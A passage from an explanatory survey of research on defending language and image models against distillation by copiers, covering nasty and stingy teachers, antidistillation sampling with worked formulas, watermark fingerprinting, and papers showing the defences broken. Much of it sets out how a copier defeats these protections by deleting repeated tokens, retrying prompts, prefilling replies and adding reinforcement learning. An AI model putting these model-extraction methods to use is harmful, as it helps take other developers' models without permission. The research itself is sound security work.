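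If a stingy teacher keeps only the first two of the earlier normal logits, 12, 8 and 0, the soft label at temperature 20 changes from (0.42, 0.35, 0.23) to (0.55, 0.45, 0). The student has to learn that a carrot is impossible but that a car and a truck are almost equally likely. With a hundred classes, the retained ones are those that look most alike, and the label blurs the distinctions that the student most needs. At temperature 1, however, both labels are (0.982, 0.018, 0.000), so the harm depends on the copier using a high temperature.

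*Adversarial Sparse Teacher* (Yilmaz and Keles, 2024) reports large drops in student accuracy at temperature 20. On CIFAR-100, a ShuffleNetV2 student with a baseline of 72.1% scored 65.0% with a nasty ResNet-18 and 50.5% with a stingy one. The paper also presents a way to train sparsity into the classifier. The owner first uses a normal classifier to make adversarial pictures, which have small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. The new classifier then learns to give the unchanged pictures soft labels close to its own outputs on the adversarial ones, with only the highest logits kept, while still ranking the true class first. This gives the soft labels a definite target, whereas the nasty loss only pushes them away from those of a normal copy. The student fell to 43.3% and the teacher lost 1.7 points. Both the adversarial pictures and the sparsity mattered. With sparse outputs from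 ordinary pictures the student scored 68.5%, and in a separate test with a ResNet-18 student, adversarial outputs without the sparsity did no harm.

### Whether any of these teachers is undistillable

To call a teacher "undistillable" is literally to make a claim about every possible student, which no list of failed students can prove. In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) adopted a definition that lets a test at least disprove the claim. They call a teacher distillable if some method of training on its soft labels produces a student that outperforms the same student trained without the teacher, using label smoothing, which mixes a small equal share for every class into the true labels. They tried seven such methods.

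By this standard, nasty and stingy teachers were distillable in every combination tested. The best student beat its baseline by 0.1 to 1.5 points with nasty teachers and by 0.02 to 0.75 with stingy ones. Many of these margins are small enough to be due to chance, especially since Ye and colleagues took the best of seven scores. High-temperature composition had always beaten the baseline in the 2022 experiments. With nasty teachers it did so in only one of six combinations here, where label smoothing had generally made the baseline harder to beat. A copier with a full set of labelled pictures would therefore have gained little from these teachers.

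The scores also varied widely with the method. On CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 students of one nasty teacher scored from 6.2% to 72.8%. With a stingy teacher, ordinary distillation gave 72.6%, compared with the 50.5% that Yilmaz and Keles had measured for the same student architecture. The teachers in the two experiments had different architectures, but the training settings are a likelier explanation for the 22-point gap. A copier can try several methods and keep the best student, so the highest score matters most to the teacher's owner.

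Ye and colleagues then proposed a defence that removes the extra information from soft labels without making them misleading. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy for the average divergence between each picture's soft label and the average soft label of its class, measured at the temperature that makes this divergence largest. If the penalty reached zero, every BMW would get the same soft label, so nobody could tell from the labels which BMW looks like a truck. None of the seven methods beat the baseline with these teachers, although the best came within 0.03 to 0.25 points. The teachers also became slightly more accurate.

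Even that result applies only to copiers who already have the correct labels. Every teacher described here still predicts the right class about as often as a normal one, so a copier with unlabelled pictures can train on the top class alone, as they can against the query-time defences.

### Why the method does not work on text

A nasty teacher harms the student model through the probabilities it assigns to the wrong classes, and a service that returns only text does not release those probabilities. Raising the temperature increased the carrot's probability from 0.018 to 0.259, but the copier cannot raise the temperature of text it has already received.

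Suppose a language model had the nasty probabilities in the first table for its next token. If the software always takes the most likely token, it writes "BMW", as it would with the normal model, and the student learns the right answer. If it draws tokens at temperature 1, it writes "carrot" 1.8% of the time, which gives the student some bad training data but also gives customers the same errors. At that rate, an answer of a thousand tokens would contain about 18 such errors, and the model would continue from each of them. A retrained language model therefore has to resist distillation through the tokens it writes.

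A service that returns probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens is closer to the stingy teacher. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that these truncated lists give a student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and the student learns less well from them. But the copier can ignore the list and train on the text.

A picture of a BMW has only one correct class, but a sentence can often continue in several ways that serve the reader equally well. The owner of a language model can therefore choose among them based on how poorly each would train a student.

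## Antidistillation sampling for language models

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, alters a teacher model's output one token at a time. Before each token, the method estimates how much training on each possible next token would harm a student model. It then makes the harmful tokens more likely and the helpful ones less likely. The teacher's weights do not change, and whoever is copying the teacher receives only text.

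### From one training step to a score for every token

Besides the teacher, the method needs a proxy student and a task to protect, such as solving school mathematics problems. The proxy has weights θₚ, and its loss on the task, ℓ(θₚ), is the cross-entropy on a set of worked answers. The teacher's owner wants training on the teacher's text to raise this loss, whereas ordinary training lowers it.

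Let c be the text so far and x a candidate for the next token. If the proxy trained on x, one step of gradient descent would change its weights to

θₚ⁺ = θₚ + η ∇log p(x | c; θₚ)

The gradient ∇log p lists how fast the log-probability of x rises as each weight increases, and η is the size of the step. The step makes the proxy more likely to write x after c. It also changes the proxy's loss on the protected task by

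Δ(x) = ℓ(θₚ⁺) − ℓ(θₚ)

Savani and colleagues call Δ a penalty, which can mislead, because the defence favours tokens with a high one. A positive Δ means that training on x would make the proxy worse at the task. With θₜ for the teacher's weights, T for the temperature and λ for the perturbation strength, the software draws the next token with probability proportional to

exp( log p(x | c; θₜ)/T + λ Δ(x) )

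At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling. At higher values the penalty counts for more against the teacher's own preferences.

In this form, the rule requires too much computation for any service to run. For every token, the service would have to compute a separate gradient for each vocabulary entry, then measure the proxy's loss on the whole set of worked answers after the corresponding gradient step. Savani and colleagues avoid this with two changes.

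They begin by letting the step size shrink towards zero. For a very small step, the change in the loss is proportional to the step, so that

Δ(x)/η → ⟨∇ℓ(θₚ), ∇log p(x | c; θₚ)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when training on x pushes the weights in a direction that raises the loss. Dividing by η scales all the penalties equally, and the owner can compensate by adjusting λ. The gradient of the loss, g = ∇ℓ(θₚ), no longer depends on the token or the text, so the owner can compute it once, on as much data as necessary, and store it.

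That still leaves one gradient of log p for each token in the vocabulary. But an inner product is the same in either order, so it is also the rate at which log p(x) changes when the proxy's weights move along g. The owner can estimate this rate by moving the weights a small distance ε each way and comparing the results:

Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x | c; θₚ + εg) − log p(x | c; θₚ − εg) ] / 2ε

Moving along g raises the loss, so θₚ + εg is a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task, and θₚ − εg is a slightly better one. A token's penalty is positive if the worse copy is more likely to write it than the better copy. One forward pass computes the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so one pass through each copy is enough to find every token's penalty.

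The original formula compared the worse copy with the unaltered proxy. Later versions of the paper use the centred difference above, whose error shrinks with ε² rather than ε. The algorithm box in the latest version still has the older formula. Both formulas need two proxy passes.

The complete procedure is short:

1. Compute g on data from the protected task, and save the two shifted copies of the proxy.
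2. Run the teacher and both copies on the text so far.
3. Subtract the better copy's log-probabilities from the worse copy's and divide by 2ε.
4. Multiply these penalties by λ, add them to the teacher's log-probabilities divided by T, and draw a token from the resulting distribution.
5. Add the token to the text and return to step 2.

The list Gz in gradient redirection, Mazeika and colleagues' defence for classifiers, contains the same quantity. In antidistillation sampling, the classes are tokens and z is the gradient of the task loss. A classifier's owner can release a mixture of classes as a soft label, but a language model has to output one token and then continue from it.

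The approximation's accuracy depends on ε. Savani and colleagues checked it on GPT-2 Large, which is small enough for the exact calculation to fit in memory. When ε was too small, rounding errors swamped the difference between the copies, and when it was too large, the change in log p was no longer proportional to the shift. They used 10⁻⁴ for the main experiments and advise owners to test the value on their own proxy. On GSM8K, sampling with the approximation could outperform sampling with the exact inner product.

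### A worked token

Suppose the teacher is choosing the first word of a solution from three candidates, with ε = 0.01, λ = 0.2 and a temperature of 1. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token | Teacher | Worse proxy | Better proxy | Penalty | λ × penalty | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.441 | 0.459 | −2 | −0.4 | 0.38 |
| Alright | 0.30 | 0.309 | 0.291 | +3 | +0.6 | 0.52 |
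| Let | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The penalty for "First" is ln(0.441/0.459)/0.02, or −2, so training on it would help a student slightly. Adding λ times the penalty to a log-probability multiplies the probability by exp(λ × penalty). The three products are 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.402, 0.3 × 1.82 = 0.547 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.049, gives the last column. "Alright" becomes more likely than "First", a change that a reader would hardly notice.

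The two words are equally likely at λ = 0.14. Below that, "First" remains the most likely, and at λ = 1 "Alright" has a probability of 97%. Temperature also affects the probabilities, because it divides the teacher's log-probabilities but not the penalties. At T = 0.5, the teacher's preference for "First" counts double, so "First" is still the most likely at λ = 0.2, with a probability of 58%.

The rule sets no minimum teacher probability for a token. If a fourth, nonsensical candidate had a teacher probability of one in a million and a penalty of +30, the software would draw it about once in 2,600 times at λ = 0.2 and 66% of the time at λ = 0.5. Large penalties are also more plausible for improbable tokens, since training the proxy on a token to which it already assigns high probability barely changes its weights, while training it on an unlikely one changes them considerably. A real vocabulary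 has many thousands of such candidates at every position, so a moderate increase in λ can turn text with slightly unusual word choices into obvious nonsense.

### Results on mathematics and general knowledge

The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion weights that DeepSeek made by distillation. The proxy was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, so they came from different developers, as they probably would in practice. The rule adds the proxy's penalties to the teacher's scores token by token, so the proxy and teacher need matching vocabularies, which is easy to arrange when both are Qwen models.

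The benchmarks were GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH and, in later versions, MMLU. Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of each training set to compute the loss ℓ. They trained the students with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights. To score an answer, they let the model write its trace, appended a "Final Answer" heading with an opened answer box, and gave it 32 more tokens to fill the box. This scoring favors the teacher, because even a badly rambling trace counts as a success if the model fills the box correctly.

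On MMLU, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy from 52% to as little as 40%, while the teacher's fell by about 4%. Raising the temperature enough to cause the same loss in the teacher left the student's accuracy almost unchanged. Savani and colleagues suggest that results in this range, where the teacher loses no more than about 5%, may be the most practical. In his April 2025 talk on behalf of the group, Kolter reported that the student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to about 45% with the teacher's at 80%.

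All these students may still have gained from the teacher. To push the GSM8K student below its undistilled baseline, the defence had to lower the teacher's accuracy to about 70%. In one comparison on the conference slides, training on normal traces raised the student 30 points above the baseline, while training on perturbed traces left it 6 points below. Kolter estimated that the teacher lost a quarter to a third of its accuracy and said that an owner would not want to accept that loss. He described the method as an early exploration and not yet practical, partly because it needs two extra passes through the proxy model for every token.

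The trade-off also varies by task. According to the slides, when the teacher loses five points, the student loses roughly 3, 10 or 20, depending on the benchmark. An owner who chose λ on one task therefore could not expect the same protection on another.

Savani and colleagues tested whether the penalties identify harmful tokens or just add a particularly damaging kind of noise. They randomly shuffled the penalties among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which preserved the penalties' sizes but removed their connection to specific tokens. For the same loss of teacher accuracy, the real penalties harmed the student more than the shuffled ones did. This comparison is more demanding than the one with temperature, because the shuffled noise matches the size of the perturbation as well as the teacher's accuracy.

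During training, the student's loss on the perturbed traces fell, as expected when a model learns its training data, while its loss on the protected task rose. The method was derived to produce this effect, which appeared in a Llama student even though the penalties came from a Qwen proxy. Results were broadly similar when the teacher and students were all Qwen models or all Llama models.

### What the traces look like

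The published examples show the teacher's text at three values of λ, all far smaller than the 0.2 in the worked example because the real penalties are far larger. At λ = 0.0025, a penalty of about 400 multiplies a token's odds by 2.7.

| λ | Teacher's accuracy | Problem | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 82% | How much more Betty needs for a $100 wallet | Ordinary reasoning with one slip, corrected at once; near the end, "Stingy Betty" and a stray "beverage" |
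| 0.0036 | 71% | A painter's sales over a month | "XML-Rpc", a column of "fiber", and an apology for not being able to help with painting charges; then a clean solution |
| 0.0065 | 28% | How many beetles the birds in a forest eat | Rodents, alcohol, long runs of repeated Chinese characters and the word "FRAME"; then broken sentences with the right multiplications |

The final answer is correct in all three examples. In the second, the trace contains no mathematics, and the teacher solves the problem only after the trace ends. This would count as a complete success if judged by accuracy alone, but a user who wanted to follow the reasoning would get nothing from the trace. It also seems to conflict with the second of Savani and colleagues' two requirements for such a defence, that the altered text should remain probable under the teacher's normal sampling.

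The usable range of λ is narrow. Between the first and second examples, λ rises by 44% and the teacher's accuracy falls by 11 points. By the third, λ is 2.6 times its first value and accuracy has fallen by more than 50 points. Errors also compound because the teacher continues from whatever the software has sampled. Once "XML-Rpc" is in the text, an apology from an assistant that handles XML-RPC requests becomes a fairly natural continuation.

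Next to each example, Savani and colleagues print one sampled at a higher temperature, which had reduced the teacher to about the same accuracy. On the painter's problem, the high-temperature trace is fluent but swaps the numbers of large and small paintings and arrives at $960 instead of $1,200, though the answer after the trace is correct. A reader could easily miss that mistake, but not the column of "fiber" in the antidistillation trace. Obvious nonsense is also easier for a copier to remove. In the antidistillation example, a copier could delete the trace and keep the clean solution below it. Single examples can't show whether such solutions still harm a student, since the defence also affected which tokens were chosen for them.

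### A similar proxy, a known task and a passive student

The derivation measures a token's harm to the proxy, but a copier trains a different model, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the same token will harm both. Whether it does depends on the two models having learned similar things, so that the same text changes them in similar ways. The transfer from Qwen to Llama is good evidence for this, but both models had about three billion weights and probably similar abilities. Later tests with more capable students found much weaker protection.

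The defence also simplifies by computing g once, at the proxy's starting weights, and treating each token as a single tiny step from there. A real student takes thousands of steps, and the direction that would harm it changes as it learns. Loss on the protected task still rose in these experiments, so the approximation held well enough over that training. A copier who trains for longer, or mixes in other data, moves the student further from the point where the owner computed g.

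The owner also has to know what to protect. Savani and colleagues computed the loss ℓ on questions from the same benchmark they later used to test the student, which gives the defence its best chance. The loss can be almost any differentiable function, and it could cover a very large collection of tasks because the owner computes its gradient g only once, but the same g has to serve for all of them. A direction that raises the average loss over mathematics, programming and law may do little damage to any one of these, much as pushes in different directions partly cancelled out in the work of Mazeika and colleagues. This matters less for an owner who wants to keep one dangerous skill from spreading than for one who wants to protect a general assistant from competitors.

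Finally, the student in these experiments made no attempt to get around the defence. Savani and colleagues do consider a copier who tries to reverse it. They point out that when a defence turns each input into one fixed set of altered logits, a copier can collect pairs of inputs and outputs and learn to undo the change. Their own method alters every token according to the text before it and a hidden proxy, and they compare it to a stream cipher, which encrypts a message by combining it with a changing sequence of secret digits. The comparison holds for recovering the teacher's original probabilities. But the copier can read the whole text, which a cipher would hide, and so can drop traces with odd words, keep only those with correct answers, or have another model rewrite them, all without working out the penalties.

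### Marking a student instead of harming it

The loss ℓ does not have to measure a skill. In antidistillation fingerprinting, Xu and colleagues use the same method to strengthen the trace that a watermark leaves in students. They build on a 2023 watermark by John Kirchenbauer and others. At each position, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green". The original watermark adds a fixed amount to the logits of all green tokens. A student trained on this text acquires a weak preference for green tokens, which only someone with the key can measure.

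Xu and colleagues instead ask which tokens would most increase the proxy's own preference for green. Their ℓ is the total probability L that the proxy gives to green tokens at the current position. This changes with every token, so the owner can no longer store one gradient in advance. They simplify the inner product by assuming that training can change each logit equally easily and independently of the rest, which is exactly true only if the last layer alone is trainable. If q(x) is the proxy's probability for token x, the amount to add to the teacher's logit, before multiplying by λ, becomes

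q(x) · (1 − L) for a green token, and −q(x) · L for any other

Computing this takes one extra proxy pass per token instead of two. Suppose the proxy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last two are green. Then L is 0.4 and the amounts are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The original watermark would raise both green tokens equally, but this version raises the more likely one three times as much as the other. Unlikely tokens get almost no boost, which probably explains why Xu and colleagues found the text more coherent and less repetitive than ordinary watermarked text at a similar teacher accuracy.

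To test a suspect, the owner runs it on n passages, each ending in a different pair of tokens, and measures g, now the average share of probability the suspect gives to green tokens. A model that never saw marked text should score near ½, and its chance of scoring g or higher is at most exp(−2n(g − ½)²). For a green share of 52%, this bound is about 0.0003 with 10,000 passages, which is strong evidence, but 0.45 with 1,000 passages, which is essentially none. The owner can also run the test without the suspect's weights by sampling one token after each passage and counting the green ones, but this takes more passages.

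At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the new method lowered this bound from 0.09 to 0.01. Xu and colleagues also trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. The students came from a different model family than the proxy, and the test used no access to their weights or training data. With the threshold set so that no unmarked student was flagged, the new method detected 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the original watermark. At the setting used in that test, the teacher was considerably less accurate for users, at 67% compared with about 80% at a weaker setting.

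An owner could limit this drawback by marking only the answers to suspicious accounts, but a copier might then mix marked and unmarked text. The mark weakened as the marked share of the training data fell. The new method worked better than the old one over most of the range, until the share was so small that neither worked well. Its advantage also depended on the proxy. When the student differed from the proxy and the owner could test the student on its exact training data, the new method was no better than the old one on GSM8K.

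When the student was the same model as the proxy, even a strong mark barely reduced its accuracy on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage because the copier has less reason to notice anything. The mark gives the owner evidence for a complaint but doesn't stop the copier from training a working student. A copier who had another model paraphrase the text before training would probably weaken that evidence too, since the green half depends on the exact pair of tokens before each word.

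## Antidistillation sampling tested against more capable students

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a copier who asked each question once and trained a student once on the answers. Two other evaluations kept the same defence but made the copier more capable. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) let the copier clean the text of the answers, send more queries and use an extra feature of the interface. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) let the copier continue training the student after distillation.

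### Describing the copier

Libon and colleagues, a group at ETH Zurich, argue that a claim about a defence means little until it specifies whom the defence has to stop. They describe a copier by three things:

- the query budget Q, the total number of requests the copier can send to the teacher
- the data budget D, the number of distinct prompts the copier has
- the interface profile P, which covers what customers can send, what the provider does to the output before returning it, and what customers receive.

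Q is treated separately from D because they are scarce for different reasons. Good prompts take effort to write. Sending the same prompt again only requires paying the provider's fee and accepting some risk of detection, so rate limits and account monitoring restrict Q but not D. The interface profile differs between providers and changes over time. For example, many providers that once returned token probabilities have since restricted them.

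Real copiers pay for the computing they do on their own machines, but this scheme treats it as free because the provider cannot limit it.

In these terms, the copier in the original tests had Q equal to D, used a plain-text interface, and did no cleaning. Libon and colleagues found nearly the same assumptions in the other tests of text defences they reviewed.

### Cleaning the text and asking again

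For their own tests, they reused the original models and training settings with 5,231 prompts, 70% of the GSM8K training set. They focused on five perturbation strengths that lowered the teacher's accuracy by up to 20 points but kept it at or above 70%. Near the strongest of these settings, the defence cut a passive student's accuracy by about 40% and left it below the undistilled baseline, so a copier who saw that result would have discarded the data.

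The defence may reduce the teacher's accuracy more than Libon and colleagues found. Their teacher was still about 70% accurate at a strength of 0.107, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) used the same teacher and proxy on GSM8K and found that a strength of 0.08 reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%. The scoring may explain the difference, since Libon and colleagues followed the original method of prompting the model for a boxed answer after its trace.

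Deleting repeated passages from the collected text was enough to raise the student above the undistilled baseline at all five strengths. This requires no extra queries or knowledge of the defence. It works because once a nonsense token has appeared several times, it is likely to keep appearing, often until the reply reaches its maximum length. Hartman and colleagues counted about 600 repeated tokens in an average trace and classed about 59% of the text as meaningless.

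Other kinds of cleaning varied in their effect:

- When another language model also deleted stray tokens, the student lost roughly one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost. That is still more than a student loses when the owner merely raises the sampling temperature, so this cleaning weakened the defence without making it worthless.
- Having the student model rewrite the traces worked about as well at the weaker strengths.
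- Discarding traces with wrong final answers helped only marginally, although it is perhaps the most obvious filter.
- Deleting improbable tokens as well as repetitions gave worse results than deleting repetitions alone.

(A copier can also give more weight to the most useful traces, as *The Distillation Game* (2026) proposes.)

Libon and colleagues then raised the number of queries so that the copier could repeat prompts that the teacher had answered wrongly. With twice as many queries as prompts, and with repetitions deleted, the student at the three weakest strengths almost matched the accuracy of a student trained on high-temperature text from an equally accurate teacher. At those settings, antidistillation sampling therefore gave little more protection than raising the temperature, which gives hardly any.

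Repeating prompts without a larger query budget made little difference, because each repeat used a query that could have gone to a new prompt. Extra queries also helped little at the highest strength, far outside the usable range, where the teacher seldom produced a clean answer no matter how often the copier asked.

### The matched-utility budget

Libon and colleagues derive the number of queries a copier is allowed from the harm the defence does to honest users. If a defence makes the teacher wrong more often, honest users have to ask again. A copier using the same service sees the same errors, so a fair test should allow it as many retries as an honest user needs. They call the resulting number of queries the matched-utility budget, which equals D multiplied by the average number of attempts needed to get a correct answer. This is their answer to an owner who might object that doubling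 the queries is arbitrary, and that a copier with an unlimited budget could get around almost any defence.

Suppose a perturbed teacher is always right on half the prompts and right 40% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is 70%. Getting a correct answer takes one attempt on each easy prompt and an average of 1/0.4, or 2.5, on each hard one. The overall average is 1.75 attempts, so a copier with 5,231 prompts needs about 9,150 queries. If the owner strengthens the perturbation, the teacher makes more mistakes and the copier needs more queries.

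With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher strengths too. Libon and colleagues estimated this by interpolating between the query budgets they had tested. They also averaged only over prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, more than 90% of the total, so the true budget would be somewhat larger. The same budget barely helped students trained on high-temperature text, which suggests that the retries were undoing something specific to antidistillation sampling.

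The argument assumes that honest users know when an answer is wrong. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may accept a mistake. The defence harms that user more than one who retries, but a user who doesn't retry is no reason to allow the copier another query. A copier working with GSM8K has the answer key, so it can tell which answers are wrong. The budget also covers attempts per prompt rather than total traffic, and a provider is more likely to notice an account that retries thousands of prompts than a user who retries three.

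A model's owner could make retries useless by always returning the same output for the same input. *ADS-C* (2026), an adaptation of antidistillation sampling to image classifiers, does this. The defense looks weaker for language models, because a copier could reword the question slightly to get a new answer. It would also make retries useless for honest users.

### One change to the interface

Some services let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. When Libon and colleagues fixed a single opening word for every reply, the student gained about five more points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student recovered almost completely at all five strengths.

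The defence can most easily change the teacher's preferred token when the leading candidates have similar probabilities. A plausible opening word raised the probabilities of the teacher's preferred tokens in the text that followed, so the penalties changed fewer of them and the traces stayed closer to normal.

An owner can avoid this problem by not offering the feature. Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still supports it. But the effect was large for such a small change, and Libon and colleagues expect similar effects from other inputs that make the teacher more certain. They recommend retesting a defence whenever the interface changes.

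### Training the student further

In all these tests, the copier stopped after imitating the teacher. Developers of reasoning models usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at questions with known answers, and training makes correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would also use reinforcement learning.

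They first compared imitation, reinforcement learning, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning on five small base models (models without such specialised training). The combination had the highest average accuracy for all five. Its advantage over reinforcement learning alone was 6.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.8 for a Gemma model, but only 0.5 to 1.3 for three Qwen2.5 models.

They then trained students on uncleaned traces from antidistillation sampling. The main test used a Qwen2.5 student with half a billion weights and three perturbation strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. A second test used Llama-3.2-3B as the student and only the two weaker perturbations. The table gives the students' average accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K and two harder sets of mathematics problems. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

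| Traces used for imitation | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Normal | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher's accuracy cut by 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Teacher's accuracy cut by 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Teacher's accuracy cut by 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

After imitation, the 30% setting left the Qwen student 7.3 points behind one trained on normal traces, but reinforcement learning closed the gap. Only the 86% setting did lasting damage. Javaheri and colleagues attribute that damage to how bad the teacher itself had become, and no provider could offer customers such a model.

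This is weaker evidence against the defence than it seems. The Qwen student trained without a teacher reached 40.3% after reinforcement learning, so normal traces had given a lasting benefit of just 0.3 points, leaving almost no benefit for the defence to remove. Javaheri and colleagues also noticed, in another experiment, that Qwen2.5 models finished at the same level with or without earlier imitation. They suggest that these models are a poor test because reinforcement learning can improve them even when the rewards are spurious.

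The Llama student is more informative, since normal traces gave it a lasting benefit of 3.6 points. The defence worked in this case. Students trained on perturbed traces finished 5.6 and 6.5 points behind the one trained on normal traces, and reinforcement learning had widened both gaps. They also finished two to three points behind the student that had no teacher, so a copier who trained on the perturbed traces without altering them would have done better not using them. This result supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

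Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the Llama students may have done worse because their teacher was worse. An owner who wants to stop copying would care less about the reason than about how much accuracy the teacher loses. At two weaker settings, the Llama student scored 18.4% and 18.7% after imitation, against 18.5% with normal traces, so the defence made almost no difference until the teacher had lost about a tenth of its accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues think few providers would accept such a loss.

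Neither group combined cleaning with reinforcement learning, though someone copying a model in practice could do both. The Llama student that kept its disadvantage in the table had recovered substantially in Libon and colleagues' tests once they deleted the repetitions.

### Why imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other

Accuracy measures how often a model is right on its first attempt. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is right, so at high k it shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than imitation did, but imitation raised pass@k more at high k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled model's pass@k was consistently higher than its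 base model's, whereas reinforcement learning did not extend the range of problems the base model could solve.

The two training objectives explain much of this. Imitation minimises cross-entropy, which is very large when the student gives almost no probability to a solution that the teacher uses, so the student has to spread its probability over all the teacher's solutions. It does this imperfectly, and some of the probability ends up on wrong answers.

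Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward Σ q(x) r(x), where r(x) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A student that always writes the same correct solution gets the highest possible score, and it loses nothing by ignoring the others. Trainers often add a bonus for variety, βH(q), where H is the entropy of the student's distribution. Javaheri and colleagues show, adapting an earlier theorem, that this amounts to imitating an ideal teacher p*(x) = exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, under the reversed divergence:

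KL(q ‖ p*) = −(1/β) Σ q(x) r(x) − H(q) + ln Z

Minimising this is the same as maximising the reward plus the bonus. Ordinary imitation minimises KL(p ‖ q), which penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher produces. The reversed form, KL(q ‖ p), penalises the student for producing outputs the ideal teacher avoids, which concentrates its probability on correct answers.

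Reinforcement learning also depends on the student's own attempts. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, and the trainer samples eight attempts. The chance that any of them is correct is 0.08%, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. If imitation raises the student's success rate to 5%, reinforcement learning has successes to build on, because eight attempts now include a correct one 34% of the time, and 64 attempts do so 96% of the time.

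This explains how the effect of a perturbation can fade. If perturbed traces raise the success rate to only 3%, the student looks much worse after imitation, but at least one of eight attempts will still be correct 22% of the time. To do lasting harm, a defence would have to keep the success rate so low that the student almost never finds a solution to learn from.

Researchers disagree about what imitation adds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes the wider range of problems a student can solve after imitation to new knowledge rather than new patterns of reasoning. If that is right, a defence that only makes the reasoning harder to follow could leave the most valuable part, the knowledge, intact. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning also widened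 the range. If so, a copier with enough computing power would depend less on the teacher.

### Whether text can inform users and not students

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any output informative enough for a user should also be informative enough for a student, which they call dual use. A researcher and a copier may ask for the same proof steps, one to use them and the other to train on them. If the reply keeps the content of the reasoning, the copier can reconstruct an approximate trace from it. Even an unfaithful or inelegant reconstruction is enough if it brings harder problems within the student's reach before reinforcement learning begins. If the model's owner removes steps, the researcher loses them too and may switch to a competitor.

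Their best evidence concerns summaries, which large providers now show in place of full traces. They had a weak language model write full solutions from summaries of a teacher's reasoning, then trained a Llama student on those solutions. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged 21.8% on the two harder benchmarks, against 21.5% for one trained on the original traces. Solutions that the weak model wrote without the summaries gave no lasting benefit, so the useful information must have come from the summaries. Tests with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results.

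The match was less complete on easier problems. On GSM8K, the student trained on reconstructed solutions was 12 points behind after reinforcement learning, and it caught up only after a second round of imitation and reinforcement learning. Training directly on the summaries brought no lasting gain, so although they suited a reader, they had to be converted before a student could use them well, which took few resources.

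The argument is strongest for users who want to see the reasoning. Many others want only a working program or a number, and an owner can withhold the reasoning from them with little harm. Some domains are also dangerous enough to justify a real loss to honest users. Javaheri and colleagues accept this exception. They mention Claude Fable 5, whose refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly foiled an attempt to copy its skills in that field.

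It is harder to say whether an owner could keep all the information and still write it in a way that trains students badly. Javaheri and colleagues doubt it, because defences based on subtle patterns in text, such as watermarks, often fail when someone rephrases the text. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports a partial counterexample. Its defence changes the style of the traces, and students still did poorly on GSM8K after the traces were paraphrased by DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. But DIPPER is an older tool, and current language models can rewrite text much more thoroughly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a defence meant to produce fluent reasoning with little training value. A defence of that kind would refute the dual-use argument if it also withstood rewriting and reinforcement learning.

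### Costs, checkable answers and small models

A defence that can be broken can still be worthwhile if it makes copying expensive enough. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than any other part of training a language model after its initial training on text. But a company building a competitive reasoning model would pay for it anyway, so the cost the defence adds is that of extra queries. Doubling 5,231 queries is trivial, but doubling the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers would mean 16 million more, with more chances of detection. Libon and colleagues suggest judging a copier's budget against the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. By that standard, doubling the bill for queries would deter few companies.

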